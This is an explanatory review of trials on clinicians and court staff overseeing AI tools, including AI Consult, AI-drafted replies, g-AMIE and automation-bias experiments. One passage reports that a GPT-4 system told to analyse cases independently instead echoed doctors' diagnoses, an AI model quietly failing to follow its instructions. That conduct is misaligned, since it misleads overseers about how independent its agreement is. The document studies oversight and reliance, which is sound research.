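A radiologist makes one main decision about each scan, but a general practice visit involves many decisions, and a flag can arrive after the clinician has already acted. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, faced this problem when it built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped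 her catch a child's heart problem that she "would have missed on any other day".

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool's development. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The second version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns one of three signals:

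| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concerns | Nothing, though the clinician can open it |
| Red pop-up | A serious safety concern | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

A clinician who has acknowledged a red alert can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to want, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature,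 because clinicians need these readings to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

The green tick was a late addition. Before it, clinicians couldn't tell whether the tool had found no concerns or hadn't finished, so they waited in case a warning was coming. Slow responses also kept them waiting. When many clinics used the tool at once, it became too slow to be useful, so engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

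### What changed during the rollout

Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (one fewer for every 14 visits).

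In the first month, the reductions were only 6 and 4 percent, and neither was statistically significant. Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which they called "left in red". This share started at 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference at first. Penda then made the tool more reliable, appointed respected colleagues as coaches, and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it.

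The managers were therefore also reading the flags, and their comparisons gave clinicians a reason to follow the software even when it was wrong. The fall in "left in red" doesn't by itself show that care improved. The physicians' ratings are better evidence because they did not depend on the model's colours.

Physicians based those ratings on the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

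The ratings also give a rare measurement of how well the colours tracked errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, 54 percent of those that ended yellow, and 34 percent of those that ended green. The colours separated better visits from worse ones, but a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would often have been wrong. For decisions about tests, error rates were about 30 percent whatever the colour, so the signal was almost no help in spotting those errors.

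Clinicians may have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one field came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45 to 50 percent among those without it. Some of the drop could come from clinicians learning how to write notes that the software won't flag, but physician raters also found fewer errors, which suggests that this wasn't the only cause.

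A correct flag helps only if the practitioner sees it. Early in the rollout, an infant who later died came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but at that stage alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

### Did patients do better?

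A later trial, which appeared in 2026, made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. They measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

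Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent, but could have missed a smaller improvement. A panel of Kenyan family physicians again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group, but the trial found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with fever.

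The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4 percent of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use may have weakened its effect on patients. This is plausible, but it is also possible that many of the errors the tool prevents would not have made a patient noticeably worse within two weeks.

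### Alerts that clinicians dismissed

Clinicians have responded far less to other hospital tools. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and classed 40 as positive. Results were less consistent for tools that predict risks or advise clinicians. In this group, the trials with neutral or limited results tended to deliver the output as an interrupting alert or an extra risk score that needed a response.

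The largest of these trials, *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (Wright, Schreiber and colleagues, 2023), tested alerts about diagnoses missing from patients' records. According to Ceccarelli and colleagues, the system identified 4.6 times more missing diagnoses than usual practice, but clinicians accepted only 22.1 percent of alerts and later measures of care did not improve significantly. In another trial, alerts barely changed the share of patients who completed HPV vaccination (2.3 percent compared with 2.2 percent). In a third, seeing a model's risk scores for surgical patients did not significantly improve clinicians' own predictions of complications.

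*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested alerts for emergency dispatchers in Denmark. Dispatchers recognised 93.7 percent of cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Because they already recognised nine in ten arrests unaided, the alerts could not have added much even if dispatchers had heeded every one. Ceccarelli and colleagues instead attribute the result to dispatchers ignoring the alerts.

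Tools that hospitals had built into an existing routine did better in the review. In one trial of decision support for pneumonia in emergency departments, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38 percent lower. In another, prompts based on a model's predictions raised the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4 to 13.5 percent. In their review of emergency departments, Saleem and colleagues similarly found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with a good fit to the workflow than with the algorithm's accuracy alone.

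This pattern comes from comparing very different trials, and Ceccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that no single trial tested it directly. They sorted the tools after the results were known, and the distinction between an "alert" and an "integrated" tool is unclear, since the successful prompts about serious illness also asked clinicians to do something. Their tallies are also unreliable. The results they list for the 15 trials of predictive and advisory tools add up to 16, and elsewhere they count 14.

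AI Consult is another reason to doubt that interruption alone is the problem. Its red alerts interrupted clinicians in a large share of visits, but clinicians followed the advice at least partly in about three-quarters of the alerts the panel reviewed. One likely reason is the high base rate of errors. Going by Korom and colleagues' figures, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. When errors are that common, most alerts can be right, whereas in the clinic with 20 ill patients in 1,000, five in six flags are wrong even with a fairly accurate model. The alerts also arrived within seconds of the decision, while the clinician could still change it.

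If an organisation runs a model in shadow mode, as Penda did for its comparison group, managers can count the alerts a threshold would produce and ask experts how many are right before any alerts interrupt clinicians. These checks don't show how clinicians will respond to the alerts. In the first month at Penda, reviewers judged the red alerts to be generally of high quality, but clinicians were still leaving many of them unresolved.

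## What changes when the model drafts the reasoning?

AI Consult, the tool in Penda's clinics, checks reasoning that a clinician has already written down. In many newer tools, a model instead writes the reply, the diagnosis or the findings, and a practitioner checks the text before signing it.

The software gave the Colorado team a score, so the team had to do most of the reasoning itself. If the software had written a page explaining why a family needed a visit, the team could have adopted the argument along with the conclusion. To disagree, its members would have had to check the facts on the page, look for missing ones, and consider whether the page addressed the right question.

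### What a draft leaves out

When a patient writes to a clinic about a new symptom, the clinician can give an assessment or ask for more information. If a model drafts the reply, the clinician starts from a draft that already does one or the other. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' replies with drafts from three small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Software classified the content of each reply.

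| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models without special training or instructions | Models trained to cover what clinicians consider important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A medical plan, such as a blood test | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Without special training, the models rarely asked questions and usually offered an assessment and a plan. A clinician who checked such a draft sentence by sentence might find every sentence correct and still miss that the right reply was a question. Training removed much of this tendency.

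Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice when a drafted reply is wrong by asking 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulation. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

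In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts without edits. Only five noticed the problem in the child's case, and one corrected all four drafts. Even so, 90 percent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

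All 20 doctors worked with drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. It also doesn't show that omissions are harder to catch than visible errors, because most doctors missed the misspelled medicine too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, confident text may make automation bias more likely, but describes this as plausible rather than directly tested.

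### What checking costs

Suppose a clinician takes three minutes to write a reply. With a draft, she spends 30 seconds reading it, 90 seconds comparing it with the patient's record, and a minute editing, which also adds up to three minutes. If she skips the record, she finishes in half the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a draft can save time mainly because clinicians are tempted not to check it.

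Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the editing part of this work. They compared each draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message and measured how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. On a set of partly synthetic messages, drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, covered 43 percent of the clinician's content, but only 20 percent of the draft content matched anything the clinician had written. On a measure that combines the two, the drafts would reduce editing by about 26 percent.

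A colleague's reply would have reduced it by only 24 percent. Much of the editing would therefore reflect differences between clinicians rather than errors by the model. The estimate also assumes that clinicians would keep editing until they had the reply they would have written unaided, but the doctors in Biro's simulation often stopped much sooner. Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), emphasises the time doctors can lose to mistakes, but the researchers estimated edits and did not time any clinicians.

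*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live hospital pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

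A similar problem arises with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit threads from clinician communities. Contributors described notes that left things out, attributed statements to the wrong speaker or included invented content. Catching these errors depended partly on how much time they had for review. Nobody verified the accounts, and the researchers searched for words such as "error" and "hallucination", so the threads can't show how common the problems are.

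### Approving a drafted diagnosis and plan

Google has tested a more ambitious arrangement, in which a model interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and a plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the system, g-AMIE, in 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. g-AMIE asked about symptoms by text chat but had instructions not to give individual medical advice. It then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient. An experienced physician who had not taken part in the chat could edit both, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The physician remained accountable for the decision.

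For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as g-AMIE. The overseeing physicians didn't know who or what had written each draft. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans higher than those of either group. The comparison probably understates what the clinicians can do, since they were not used to interviewing patients by text while withholding advice.

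The overseeing physicians approved 93.3 percent of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits. But their edits to its notes improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Edits to the early-career physicians' drafts improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios.

One reason may be that a better draft leaves less to improve. Some edits also had other aims, such as shortening g-AMIE's long notes or making them suitable for billing, and the raters may have disagreed with the editors on medical questions. Still, a manager who sees many edits in a system like this can't assume that the physicians are correcting errors.

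Reviewing a case took physicians about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. In interviews, they said reviewing and editing the notes took considerable effort.

One of g-AMIE's notes shows how an omission can distort the reasoning in a draft. The model left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely because the patient had no such pain. Someone who read only the note would have found the argument consistent. The physicians could compare each note with the full transcript, and Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected invented or misremembered details.

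A transcript is less helpful when nobody asked a necessary question. On average, g-AMIE covered 64 percent of the warning signs that the designers had listed for each scenario, compared with 40 and 52 percent for the two groups of clinicians. A good clinician would not ask about every item, but a physician who reviews the case afterwards has to notice a missing question without having met the patient.

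A later version of AMIE interviewed real patients at a clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) analysed 98 patients who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. A physician watched each chat for safety and never had to stop one. The patient's clinician then received the transcript and a summary that included a list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also drafted a plan for treatment and tests, but the researchers did not show it to the clinician or the patient. The study therefore did not test what happens when a clinician has to approve a drafted plan.

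AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases and had it at the top in 56 percent. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' diagnoses about equally. But the clinicians may have read AMIE's list before making their own, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have agreed with AMIE independently. Patients had also seen possible diagnoses, which may have changed how they described their symptoms.

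In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported that they had no chance to read either the transcript or the summary before the visit.

### Should the model or the clinician go first?

If a draft influences its reader, it might be better for the reader to form an opinion first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared forming an opinion before seeing the draft with reading the draft first. Seventy doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps.

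In one group, 27 doctors saw an analysis from a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. After seeing its analysis, they could keep or revise their answers.

The system also produced a synthesis of the two analyses, showing which diagnoses came from the doctor, the model or both, where they disagreed, and what supported or weakened each diagnosis. Doctors in the second group saw the synthesis immediately after the model's analysis, while those in the first could choose to open it. All the doctors could then discuss the case with the model.

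Two doctors graded each set of answers without knowing which group it came from.

| How the answers were produced | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Doctors who saw it after answering | 82% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The model's median score was 89.5 percent (rounded to 90 in the paper's abstract), based on 30 sets of answers, five for each case. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of the doctors who used it. Both groups of doctors who used the model scored significantly higher than doctors with conventional resources.

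The difference between 85 and 82 percent was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and could have missed a smaller one. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percent better (95 percent confidence interval, 1.1 to 16 percent) than those who saw it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they listed evidence for and against each diagnosis.

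This result counts against a general rule of delaying the model's input, and against Zhang's proposal to introduce recommendations late. But the model was very accurate on these cases, so its influence usually helped. With a less accurate model, the same influence could have lowered the scores.

Doctors in the second group gave answers both before and after seeing the model's analysis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, or 8 percent. In 11 of those 12 cases the score fell by one point out of four, and in the other it fell by two. An average improvement can therefore hide cases in which a doctor gave up a better answer. The gains may not all be due to the model, since doctors sometimes improve an answer just by reconsidering it.

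Everett and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the design of the collaboration. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who had an ordinary chatbot did not improve significantly, although the model alone had a median score of 92 percent. That comparison is suggestive, but the trials had different doctors, and those in the earlier one had less experience with AI. About 32 percent were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8 percent in the new trial.

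### When the model anchors on the clinician

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. People usually worry that doctors will anchor on the model's answer, and Everett and colleagues think this is likely when the model's analysis comes first. They also found that the model anchored on the doctors' answers.

The instructions told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. After noticing signs that it was not doing so, the researchers compared 29 cases in which the model had seen a doctor's answers with 29 in which it had not. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent analysis in 48 percent of the cases where it had seen them, compared with 3 percent when an analysis written without a doctor's answers was checked against a matched doctor's diagnoses. The next steps overlapped completely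 in 52 percent of cases when the model had seen the doctor's answers and 24 percent when it had not.

The researchers planned this comparison only after seeing the transcripts, and it covered just two of the written cases. But the difference in diagnoses is large, and it affects how much a second opinion can add. The model listed five diagnoses, so if three repeated the doctor's, only two could be new.

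It also makes agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right 75 percent of the time. An independent model agrees with 90 percent of her correct diagnoses and 20 percent of her wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that she is right rises to 93 percent:

(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20) = 0.93

Now suppose that seeing her answer makes the model agree with 70 percent of her wrong diagnoses. When it agrees, the chance that she is right is then 79 percent, barely higher than before she asked. The numbers are invented. On the screen, agreement influenced by her answer would look the same as independent agreement.

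A designer could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing her the result only after she has answered. The two opinions would then be independent of each other. The trial did not test this combination, because the second group pasted in the case and their answers together.

### A court tool that quotes its sources

Some drafts are easier to check than to write. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request, though the files in the study averaged about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court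 had granted judgment and found that 4 percent had defects serious enough that it should have refused.

The tool drafts a finding on each legal requirement, such as whether the company sued within the time limit, but does not draft the judgment itself. It works in several steps:

1. The software retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to the requirement.
2. A language model extracts quotations and tables from them.
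3. The software looks for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find.
4. The model uses the remaining extracts to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that links to the sources.

The researchers tested the tool with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. On average, students with the tool were right about each requirement 5.3 percentage points more often and worked 25.9 percent faster. The largest gains came where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a specific fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment and the time limit rose from 78 to 88 percent.

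The students accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes. They did better than the doctors in Biro's simulation, though the tasks were very different. The students also had to decide on each requirement separately, whereas Biro's doctors could approve a whole message at once. The links may therefore explain only part of the difference.

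A link lets a reader quickly confirm that a date appears on page 2, but not that page 40 has no conflicting date, particularly if the software never retrieved that page. Worledge and colleagues say that such retrieval failures were rare in the cases they used for development. The trial contained too few defective cases to show reliably how well people catch them. Students with the tool noticed 17 of 18 requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, compared with 11 without it, but they found 12 of 19 problems with the debtor's address, compared with 13 without it.

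### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Designers have proposed several ways to make drafts easier to check, but the studies above mostly tested whole systems, so they can't show how much each feature helped.

| Remedy | What it could make easier | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Links to exact quotations | Checking facts in the draft | Worledge and colleagues compared a tool with links with no AI, but not with the same tool without links |
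| Marked uncertainty | Choosing which statements to check first | Everett and colleagues propose it for future systems but did not test it |
| Separating facts from conclusions | Seeing where the model's inferences begin | Vedadi and colleagues used this layout for every draft, so they had nothing to compare it with |

The third layout follows a standard medical note, with separate sections for what the patient reported, what a clinician measured, the assessment, and the plan. Ten physicians helped design the screen, which is a reason to think it suits how they work. But colleagues who used it still made some diagnoses worse with their edits.

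In an experiment described by Worledge and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison by giving 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting reduced task time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting leaves the original text in front of readers, so they can still find anything the model overlooked.

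Marking uncertain statements would help only if the model were less confident about the ones it got wrong. It can't reveal a symptom the model overlooked, because the draft has no sentence about it, and links and separate sections have the same limitation. A practitioner who writes down her own answer before opening the draft, a form of cognitive forcing, at least has something to compare it with.

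## Can practitioners catch the model's errors?

A practitioner who makes the final decision has to reject wrong outputs before they harm anyone, and also notice when the model has become unreliable so that somebody can repair it or switch it off. She may manage one without the other. For example, a doctor may reject a wrong reading because it conflicts with a symptom, without considering whether the model has become unreliable. A colleague who suspects that the model is failing may still not know which of today's outputs are wrong.

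Noticing a decline is hard partly because one person sees few cases. Suppose a doctor classifies heart recordings as normal or abnormal and is right 80 percent of the time. A model that makes its mistakes independently of hers is right 90 percent of the time. They will disagree about 26 percent of recordings:

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26

If the model's accuracy falls to 60 percent, the practitioner and the model will disagree on about 44 percent of recordings. Over ten recordings, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, which could easily be chance. Unless she soon learns which answers were right, she may also blame the extra disagreements on her own performance that day.

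### An experiment with a failing model

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested both abilities with an AI that they made progressively worse. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Of these participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced physicians, though the paper calls them all physicians. Before starting, the participants read that the AI had reached 96 percent accuracy in earlier testing.

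The sounds came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half worked under cognitive forcing, which meant they listened, gave an answer and said how confident they were before they saw the recommendation. They could then change their answer.

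| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' accuracy with the AI | 81% | 58% |
| Confidence in their own answers (out of 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

In the first block, participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI, so they were rejecting some of its mistakes. But they were less accurate than the forcing group's initial answers. Those answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the sounds had not become harder. The AI's wrong recommendations were leading participants to make mistakes they could have avoided alone.

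This is clearest in the last block, where only two answers were possible and the AI's was always wrong. Every switch to the AI's answer therefore turned a correct classification into a mistake. A participant who noticed the pattern could have scored 100 percent by always choosing the other answer.

Few participants noticed the decline. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5 percent) said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5 percent said they had noticed the decline.

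There was no sign that answering first helped. In the last block, the forcing group scored 52 percent and the other group 65 percent. Judging by the spread of scores, a gap of this size between two groups of 24 could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken each disagreement with the AI as a reason to doubt themselves, because they had read that it was 96 percent accurate. In the forcing group, confidence in the initial answers dropped sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers did not become less accurate.

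The researchers list several limits. Many participants were beginners, although experience made no difference in the analysis. They worked in a laboratory on one isolated task, with no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult. The decline was fast and always came in the same order. Because the last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, Schlicker and colleagues can't tell which lowered the scores. A real malfunction might be subtler or intermittent, and clinicians on a ward are often tired and short of time, which suggests that the failure was easier to notice in the experiment than it would be in a hospital.

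### What happened with mammograms

Researchers already had evidence that wrong suggestions mislead specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

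| Radiologists' experience | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience seems to have helped, but the group had only five people, so it is hard to say how much. The AI system was simulated, and it was wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate. Every radiologist had its suggestions throughout, so the experiment can't show how many of the wrong answers they would have given unaided.

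That missing comparison affects how researchers count automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, although some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI.

An eye-tracking study from July 2026 does include unaided readings. Taib, Partridge and colleagues report in *Automation bias in action* that the ten participants read mammograms for the NHS screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the images first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives results for 60 test cases. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71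 percent without the tool and 39 percent with it. With the tool, their eyes also paused slightly less often and for slightly less time on these images.

The readers handled false alarms better. On the 14 cases without cancer that the AI wrongly marked, they cleared 39 percent with the tool and 21 percent without it. The tool gives each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one example, it put three marks on a healthy woman's images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so with the tool.

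This was a small pilot study, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Readers who expect a cancer in most images may search differently. Still, the study supports the earlier concern about missing flags.

Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, suggests several safeguards, including teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But teaching may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

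### Why did cognitive forcing work in an earlier experiment?

Schlicker and colleagues had expected answering first to help, partly because of an experiment with members of the public. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

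Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table covers only the meals the AI got wrong.

| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation straight away | 8% | 64% |
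| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy, and forcing restored a little under half of what was lost. But across all meals, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57 percent) and without it (56 percent), so they presumably gained less from the AI when it was right. They also found the forcing designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can reduce performance and trust.

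The results probably differed partly because errors were easier to see in the meal experiment. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and its errors came from overlooking the one with the most carbohydrate. Someone who had already identified the bread could see that it was missing from the list. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal". A participant who disagreed could replay the recording, but had no reasoning to inspect.

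The comparison groups differed too. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with explained suggestions. They cite evidence that the presence of an explanation can increase over-reliance, so forcing may have looked good partly because the alternative was poor. Schlicker and colleagues compared forcing with the AI's verdict alone. They had also told participants that the AI was highly accurate, and medical students probably find it harder to judge a heart murmur confidently than people find it to judge a plate of food. Neither team varied these features separately, so the reason for the difference in results remains unclear.

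Other research on this question is just as mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. The methods tested, including explanations and forcing, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative one in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they offer little direct evidence about practitioners.

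Designers therefore can't assume that a box for the practitioner's own answer will protect anyone from the model's errors. The box seems most promising where the practitioner can also check the model's reasons against something she can see for herself.

### Help that works when the model is right

AI support can raise average accuracy but help little with the cases the model gets wrong. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 members of the public to questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, they also tested showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

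This help raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 percent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which was not statistically significant. The second answer was sometimes correct, but people tended to choose the first.

Unlike the radiologists, these people did not do measurably worse when the model was wrong, possibly because the questions were so hard that they would have answered few correctly on their own. Specialists answering questions in their own field might reject more of the model's errors. Xu and colleagues also tested only one model.

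Their results also bear on another safeguard Dratsch suggested, showing practitioners how confident the AI is. GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, so displaying it would have helped people little. On the questions about deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

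Practitioners have done better outside the laboratory. After Allegheny County introduced its child protection score in August 2016, a software fault made some database searches return zeros, so the score left out parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that call workers should have seen and compared them with those displayed. Most were equal or close, but some were far apart.

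The county's default was to investigate the highest-risk referrals, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They investigated 66 percent of the referrals marked for investigation by default, but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake.

Workers also disregarded some scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and to around 30 percent of the rest. The additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the agency then accepted for services more than half of the cases with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

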